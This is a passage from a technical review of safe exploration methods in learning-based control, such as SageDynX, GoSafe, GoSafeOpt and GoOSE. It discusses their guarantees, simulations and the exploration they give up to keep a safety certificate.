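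As in SafeMPC, the system can return to the safe set by following the rest of the old plan, and then switch to the safe set's own policy. Here this extended plan also solves the new planning problem, because $M_n$ can only shrink. A new plan therefore always exists, which SafeMPC cannot guarantee.

Sometimes the controller finds no sufficiently uncertain destination from its current state. It then completes the old plan, returns to the safe set and searches again from there. According to the paper, this step is included mainly for the proof and rarely happens in practice.

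The theorem for SageDynX keeps the guarantees of safety and termination. It adds that, over $H$ steps, the final policy earns nearly as much as the best connected policy that is truly safe with margin $\epsilon$, even if the latter starts from the best state in the safe set. The theorem also requires the model to be accurate to within $\epsilon_c$ throughout the safe set, so the engineer can enlarge this set only where the controller has already learned the dynamics well.

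How close "nearly" is depends on the same constants as before. With $L=1.1$, 10-step plans and a reward that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the stopping test permits a gap of about 11, or more than one unit of reward per step. The proof that the controller will eventually pass this test also contains a mistake. Its inequalities show only that the gap falls to about 17, so the test needs a looser threshold than the printed one.

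### Drone, car and pendulum simulations

Prajapat, Köhler, Zeilinger and Krause tested SageDynX on a simulated drone and a simulated racing car, with 10 random seeds each. The drone, which has six state variables, had to trace a heart shape in a steady wind while staying inside a box. The car, which has four, had to follow a path between two ellipses despite an unknown drag force. The controller planned 31 steps ahead for both.

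They compared it with a controller that never updated its model and one that explored first, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, before pursuing the task. They measured *regret*, the distance between the machine's position and the position reached under a controller that knew the true dynamics. The plots are labelled cumulative regret, but the values fall over time, so they are probably running averages.

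SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either alternative in both tasks. It strayed from the ideal path at first to collect data, then quickly came close to it. Computing one sequence of actions for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, about half the car's 60-millisecond time step. There were no constraint violations.

The comparison favours SageDynX because neither alternative learned during the task. Part of the tenfold improvement may therefore come just from updating the model during the task. A better test would have included a controller that updated its model with the data the task provided, without seeking out uncertain states.

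A third test used a hanging pendulum that had to swing towards a target next to a wall. SageDynX again had much less regret than the controller that never learned, which avoided high speeds because its model was too uncertain. The pendulum also shows how far the theorem is from practice. In the distance measure that the proofs use, the pendulum's equations have an $L$ of about 1.15 when the plan contains no feedback, so the theory has to allow for an error growing 70-fold over 31 steps, although errors in a real hanging pendulum don't grow like that.

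The simulations also depart from the theorem. The program approximated $M_n$ with 15 sampled dynamics functions for the drone and the car and 50 for the pendulum. It left out the extra safety margin that a proof based on samples needs, and it planned fixed sequences of actions instead of feedback rules. The drone's safe set consisted of states near zero velocity at any position, so the drone could "return" by slowing down where it was. This is practical, but it conflicts with the assumption that the controller can steer between any two states of the set within the planning horizon. Flying from one corner of the box to the opposite one takes 50 steps even at the highest permitted speed.

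The drone's starting data came from a grid of 256 points over the entire permitted range of states and actions, with two values per variable. A safe explorer could not have collected these data. The car's 64 starting points were more realistic because they were concentrated near its initial state.

The paper describes two limitations of its method. The method plans for the worst possible noise at every step, which may be too cautious, and the paper suggests using a weaker, probabilistic guarantee instead. Also, the safety guarantee has no time limit, but the performance guarantee covers only the next $H$ steps, so a policy that is nearly optimal over 31 steps may be poor for a whole race.

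### Other ways to learn in a single run

In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) had already combined exploration and a task in one run. Their example is a robot that picks up an unfamiliar payload and has to learn how it moves with the load before carrying it past obstacles. The robot explores until it finds a path to the goal that is safe for every model still possible, then follows it.

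One method avoids relying on the RKHS norm and the Lipschitz constant of the unknown dynamics by using data from similar systems. Before deployment, a neural network learns features that describe robots with many different payloads. During the run, the robot adjusts only the network's last layer, which combines these features linearly. Only a limited number of coefficients are then uncertain, so the error bounds can be much tighter than those of a GP. The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the quality of the earlier training, both of which an engineer can test in advance. It also requires bounded disturbances and an initial safe set that is invariant for every payload.

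The safety guarantee holds jointly over the entire run, even if its length is unknown or an obstacle blocks the only path to the goal. Lew and colleagues also tested their method on a physical, spacecraft-like robot that glides on a flat surface, whereas SageDynX has run only in simulation. However, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* points out that exploration in Lew and colleagues' method is not guaranteed to reduce the uncertainty, and that their analysis assumes the task will eventually become feasible.

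A 2023 method by Soloperto, Müller and Allgöwer guarantees exploration, but only in the limit of infinite time, and it cannot handle probabilistic noise. According to the same comparison, it scores each plan by the information that plan would provide in the worst case. This works badly when the model is poor. If the drone's updraught could be anything from weak to strong, no single plan reaches 3 m in every case, so the worst-case score of aiming for that height may be close to zero. SageDynX would try the plan anyway, because a miss would also provide information.

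*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies similar ideas to recurrent neural networks, which have an internal memory, and learns the network's output layer. Like SageDynX, it compares an optimistic and a pessimistic plan and stops exploring when their costs differ by at most $2L\epsilon H$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, $\epsilon$ the accuracy of the learned model and $H$ the horizon. With $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and 30 steps, the permitted difference is 0.6. It grows only in proportion to the horizon, presumably because errors in the output layer do not feed back into the predicted states. The theorem guarantees that the system is safe at all times, that each exploration phase ends after a limited number of steps, and that the controller performs nearly as well as one that knows the true parameters.

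Long runs also require more computation, because the matrix in the GP equations grows with every measurement. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates the GP with trigonometric functions and uses this approximation in SafeMPC, with an objective that favours plans through uncertain states. It compares the approximation with a full GP on computing time in a setting with resets and on exploration performance in a single continuous run. The safety guarantee covers both settings.

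## The exploration given up for the certificate

An explorer that takes only certified steps leaves some safe states unvisited. More data brings some of them within reach, because narrower error bounds allow larger certified sets and longer return plans. Data cannot help when the confidence bounds are scaled so conservatively that the learner never starts exploring, as in some of Fiedler and colleagues' SafeOpt runs. Other safe states would remain unvisited even with a perfect model, for several reasons that each have a different remedy.

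### Safe regions separated by a gap

*BOATS* (2024) includes a one-dimensional demonstration of SafeOpt in which the safe inputs lie between 0.5 and 9 and between 12.5 and 15. The lowest cost is at 14, but SafeOpt starts in the first interval. After 30 iterations, it has found a minimum in the first interval but has not reached the second.

It never will, however long it runs. Let $q(x)$ be the safety value, which must not be negative and falls to zero at $x=9$. If $L$ is a correct Lipschitz constant, then every input $x'$ in the first interval satisfies

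$$q(x')\le L\,(9-x').$$

A measurement at $x'$ certifies inputs within a distance of $q(x')/L$, which is at most $9-x'$. The certificate therefore cannot extend past 9, even if the learner has unlimited computation and knows $q$ exactly throughout the first interval.

If the engineer knew that $q$ was periodic, data from the first interval might be enough to certify inputs in the second without any steps in between. A second safe starting point near 14 would also be enough.

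Gaps between safe regions matter most when the explorer is choosing between controllers. In continuous time, a single controller's region of attraction is connected, because every trajectory in it is an unbroken path to the target. The parameter settings that keep a robot stable, however, may fall into separate ranges.

### Trying a controller with a backup ready

SafeOpt treats each trial as a single event that either succeeds or fails. But a trial on a real machine takes time, and a bad controller usually doesn't put the machine in danger immediately. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses that time to switch to a controller known to be safe.

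Their algorithm has three stages. The first is ordinary SafeOpt, with every trial starting from the same state. The second also varies the starting state, to learn the states from which each certified controller is safe. The third tries uncertified controllers. If the state reaches the edge of the region learned in the second stage, a certified controller takes over. If the trial ends without an interruption, the new controller is safe, and SafeOpt can expand from there.

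An interrupted controller may have been safe, so the algorithm rechecks its interrupted trials when the known region has grown and may repeat those it would no longer stop.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on the end of a rotating arm. The algorithm tuned two feedback gains. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, it began to try uncertified gains. It had to stop most of these trials early, but eventually found a second safe area and a controller there. The pendulum did not fall in any run. The new controller was only slightly better than the best one in the first area, so SafeOpt gave up little performance on this machine by staying in the first area.

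The safety guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's but also requires the algorithm to monitor the state continuously. In the experiment, the algorithm received 50 measurements per second and switched to the backup early to allow for the delay. It is guaranteed to find the best controller only if that controller's trajectory stays away from the edge of the largest region of states that the algorithm can learn safely. A good controller whose trajectory leaves this region on the way to the target will always trigger the backup.

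The second stage also needs a grid over the states, which becomes impractical beyond about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) replaces the grid with the states that the machine visits during safe trials. A controller that completed a safe trial is also safe when started from any state visited in that trial, so each safe trial provides many backups without further trials.

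During an uncertified trial, the machine may continue from state $x$ only if the algorithm has stored a controller $a_s$ and a state $x_s$ for which

$$l_n(a_s)\ge L_x\bigl(\|x-x_s\|+\Xi\bigr).$$

Here $l_n(a_s)$ is the lower bound on the controller's safety value, $L_x$ limits how fast that value changes with the state, and $\Xi$ is the furthest the machine can move before the next measurement. For example, suppose a stored controller keeps a robot arm at least 0.3 m from a wall, $L_x$ is 2, and the arm moves at most 0.02 m between measurements. The trial can continue while the arm is within 0.13 m of the stored state.

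The proof covers only constraints that apply separately at each moment, such as a minimum distance to a wall. It doesn't cover a limit on total wear, because the parts of a trial before and after the switch could each stay within the limit while the whole trial exceeds it.

Sukhija and colleagues simulated a robot arm with seven joints, using six state variables for the position and speed of its hand. To make the arm reach a target, each algorithm tuned two parameters in 20 runs of 200 trials. SafeOpt stayed in its first region and barely improved on the initial controller. GoSafeOpt found the second region and came within 0.007 of the best value in a grid search. SafeOpt was safe in 100% of trials and GoSafeOpt in 99.9%, which would be about 4 unsafe trials out of 4,000. These failures happened during ordinary SafeOpt steps in the new region, not during the uncertified trials. Sukhija and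 colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have failed similarly if it had started there.

On the real arm, GoSafeOpt and a version of SafeOpt designed for many parameters were both safe in three runs of 50 trials, and GoSafeOpt found a better controller. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the safe settings on the real arm formed separate regions, so GoSafeOpt may have done better simply because it could jump ahead within one connected region.

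GoSafeOpt finds a nearly optimal controller only if the optimum becomes *discoverable*, meaning that certified steps could reach it from the controllers found so far. An engineer cannot check this in advance. In the version with the guarantee, the search for new regions ends only when every remaining controller has either proved safe or triggered a backup. With three parameters and 20 values for each, this search could take thousands of trials. Both methods also need a reset before every trial, so they suit tuning a controller better than learning in a single run.

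*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar switch in much larger problems but defines safety differently. Its algorithm, SOOPER, limits the expected total cost of a run. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then returning to the backup policy. With a limit of 1, the learner can continue if the cost so far is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.5, but the backup takes over if they are 0.6 and 0.45, because their sum exceeds the limit.

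The set of usable policies provably grows until it matches the full set of policies that meet the limit, including any part not connected to the first policy. In return, a single run may exceed the limit, because the guarantee applies only to the average. The engineer must also supply a backup policy that meets the limit under every dynamics function considered possible at the start.

### The wrong shape

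A Lyapunov certificate can miss most of the safe region even if there are no gaps. Suppose the largest safe region is an ellipse that extends 4 units from the target along one axis and 1 unit along the other. Its area is $\pi\cdot4\cdot1=4\pi$. An engineer has chosen $V=x^2+y^2$, whose level sets are discs. The largest disc that fits inside the ellipse has radius 1 and area $\pi$, so the certificate covers at most a quarter of the region.

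The loss grows with the number of state variables. If a six-dimensional region extends 4 units along three axes and 1 unit along the other three, the largest ball inside it fills 1/64 of its volume.

Certifying even a quarter of the region requires $V$ to fall throughout the disc. If the system spirals slowly inwards along ellipses of the same shape as the region, its distance from the target rises during part of every turn. $V$ then rises somewhere on every disc, so no disc can be certified. With $V=x^2/16+y^2$, the same system would pass the test on the entire ellipse.

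More data cannot repair a badly shaped $V$. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) prove that their algorithm finds the largest region "for a given Lyapunov function", so by the theorem's standard an explorer that stops at the disc has explored completely. The remedy is to compute a better function. For a mechanical system, they suggest the energy of the prior model as a candidate, and the earlier sections described value functions and neural networks that adapt to the region's shape. An engineer can also combine several functions, because if each certifies a level set under the same controller, every state in the union of those sets is safe.

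### The price of a finer grid

Reachability analysis avoids the choice of shape but needs a grid, as do many of the Lyapunov checks. With 500 points per axis, a grid over two state variables has 250,000 points, which a computer that checks a million points per second would finish in a quarter of a second. Four variables would require $6.25\times10^{10}$ points and 17 hours, and six would require about $1.6\times10^{16}$ points and about 500 years. The computer would have to repeat much of this work whenever new data changed the error bounds.

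A coarser grid saves computing time but certifies less. With 20 points per axis, the six-dimensional grid has only 64 million points, and the same computer finishes in about a minute. But the spacing is about 25 times as wide, so the safety margin grows in proportion. In the scalar example from the section on fixed controllers, the margin would rise from 0.02 to 0.5. The left-hand side of that test, $2x^2(1-|x|)$, never exceeds 0.30, so no state would pass.

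In principle, then, more computation removes this loss, and an adaptive grid reduces the amount needed. If only the states near the edge of the region need fine spacing, the number of points grows roughly as though the system had one fewer state variable. For four variables, that means about $10^8$ points instead of $6\times10^{10}$, but six variables still require about $3\times10^{13}$. The table shows how other methods avoid a full grid.

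| Method | Most state variables shown | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Samples added only where the proof is inconclusive (Hsieh and colleagues) | 3 | Permission to sample the system at those states |
| A plan from the current state only (SageDynX) | 6 | An optimisation problem at every step |
| Trials of whole controllers (Sukhija and colleagues) | 7 | A reset before every trial |
| Smaller subsystems with adaptive grids (Herbert and colleagues) | 10 | Parts that affect one another only weakly |

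All of these figures come from simulations. The real robot arm had six state variables.

The statistical model also adds computation. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) proposes CoLSafe, an alternative to SafeOpt that reduces computation by replacing the GP with a weighted average of nearby measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) tests a version for agents that move between states, again on a map of Mars. This version certified 1,979 states, spent 0.79 seconds exploring and had no violations. An earlier safe explorer certified 674 states, spent 10.73 seconds exploring and had one violation.

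Both explorers were designed to stay within certified states, so the threefold difference in coverage depends on the algorithm and its settings rather than on the safety requirement itself. The new method also had a higher mean reward in the second phase (0.981 against 0.567), but that difference is harder to interpret because both methods ended at similar positions, and all the figures come from one map.

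### Measurements that the task does not need

A certified set can also grow in useless directions. SafeOpt and SafeMDP try to learn the whole boundary of the safe set, although the best setting or the shortest route may lie well inside it. A safe set that fills a 25-by-25 grid of inputs has 96 points on its edge, whereas one that fills a one-dimensional grid has two.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, reduce this waste with GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration). An algorithm with no safety rule of its own proposes a decision from the optimistic set, such as a setting to try or a place to visit. If the proposal is already in the pessimistic set, the system carries it out. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements that are certified safe and could help to decide whether the proposal is safe too. It stops when it can either certify the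 proposal or rule it out at the chosen accuracy, in which case the algorithm proposes something else.

To choose measurements, GoOSE ranks uncertain states by how useful they would be. For a rover, states on an efficient route to the goal rank higher. GoOSE then looks for a certified state where a good measurement would immediately certify one of the highest-ranked states.

GoOSE also makes fuller use of each measurement. Suppose 50 states lie in a row, and each state's lower bound is high enough to certify the next. SafeMDP adds one state per iteration, so it needs 49 iterations to certify the row. GoOSE applies the test repeatedly within an iteration and certifies the row in one.

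Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP on 800 artificial maps, where SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many measurements to find a first safe path to the goal. They then tested 64 pairs of starting points and goals on maps of 16 places on Mars. The table also includes SEO, a 2018 method that moves towards a goal but does not guarantee finding a path to it. All values are percentages of SafeMDP's.

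| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0 | 38.4 |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8 | 518 |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but its exploration route was about 18 times as long as SEO's. SEO could be the better choice for a rover that measures slopes quickly but drives slowly. Turchetta and colleagues note that GoOSE's ranking could take driving distance into account.

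GoOSE also had some help in the experiments. They fixed the confidence scaling at 3 and used 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on each Mars map to set the kernel's constants. Satellite images might provide such data for a rover, but an engineer with a new robot arm would have no equivalent source. The rover's movements were also known exactly, and only the slopes were uncertain. SageDynX, which applies the same principle to unknown dynamics, also did better than exploring first and pursuing the task later.

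The theorem does not guarantee that GoOSE needs fewer measurements than SafeMDP in the worst case. GoOSE's upper bound has the same form as SafeMDP's, because a task may require the explorer to learn the whole boundary.

Exploration that is too narrowly directed can stop expanding the safe set too early. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) analyses a rule that measures only where the result could reveal something about the optimum. Once the optimum no longer seems likely to be near the boundary, this rule keeps measuring inside the safe set and effectively stops expanding it, even if the true safe optimum is still outside. A rule that considers only the boundary keeps measuring there long after the set has stopped growing. The paper therefore combines the two rules. GoOSE avoids the first problem by investigating each proposal until it has determined whether the proposal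 can be certified.

### Compared with explorers that have no certificate

Baumann and colleagues also ran expected improvement with constraints (EIC) on the Furuta pendulum. EIC avoids settings that seem likely to fail but can still try them. In two runs, it found a controller about as good as GoSafe's after 28 and 18 trials, but the pendulum failed 10 and 7 times. GoSafe had no failures, but used 120 trials before it began to search for the second area. Part of this difference arises because EIC used a length scale ten times longer, which made it explore faster.

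GoSafe needed at least 97 more trials than EIC, which averaged 23, and avoided 8.5 failures per run. It is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding one failure justifies at least about 11 extra trials. That is doubtful for a laboratory pendulum that somebody can set upright again, but easy to believe for a robot that would need repairs.

GoSafeOpt gave up much less on the simulated arm. In a task with four parameters, it reached rewards similar to EIC's and had no unsafe trials, while EIC averaged more than 15 per run. The certificate prevented these failures, but GoSafeOpt depended on settings chosen with the help of a simulator.

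Penalties for unsafe behavior are a common alternative in reinforcement learning, and they scale to larger problems. *SafeExplorer* (2026) compares two algorithms that limit the expected cost of falls with a method that switches to a recovery policy during the run. The constrained algorithms stayed within their limits on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner for which staying safe is easy, but reached up to 19 times their limits on two four-legged robots. On one of these, the Go1, a constrained algorithm with a limit of 0.05 settled at a cost of 0.96. The robot fell more often than it did under an algorithm with no safety constraint, and earned a tenth of the reward.

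The method with interventions had the highest reward in all three environments and the fewest falls on the Go1. On the other four-legged robot, it had about as many falls as one constrained algorithm but 2.3 times the reward. These results support intervening before a fall over penalising it afterwards. They do not measure what is given up for a certificate, because the recovery method keeps falls low but does not prove that none will happen.

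Wendl and colleagues describe the same divide in the wider field, where methods with guarantees tend to do poorly on complex tasks and methods that scale usually fail to ensure safety during learning. They report that SOOPER was substantially safer and performed substantially better than other safe explorers on standard benchmarks, and they also tested it on real hardware. Because SOOPER uses neural networks, it can handle tasks that a grid cannot, but the theorem still assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics.

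Some of the exploration a certificate forbids would have ended in failure. An engineer can enlarge the certified set by assuming a smoother function, but in *PACSBO* (2024), SafeOpt ran unsafe experiments under such an assumption.

Failures can also end exploration, as happened to Moldovan and Abbeel's unconstrained rover in its crater. The certificate limits exploration unnecessarily when it excludes safe actions, but the explorer usually cannot tell which excluded actions are safe without trying them. Similarly, some of the controllers whose trials GoSafe interrupted might have kept the pendulum upright, but EIC's failures on the same machine suggest that many would not have.
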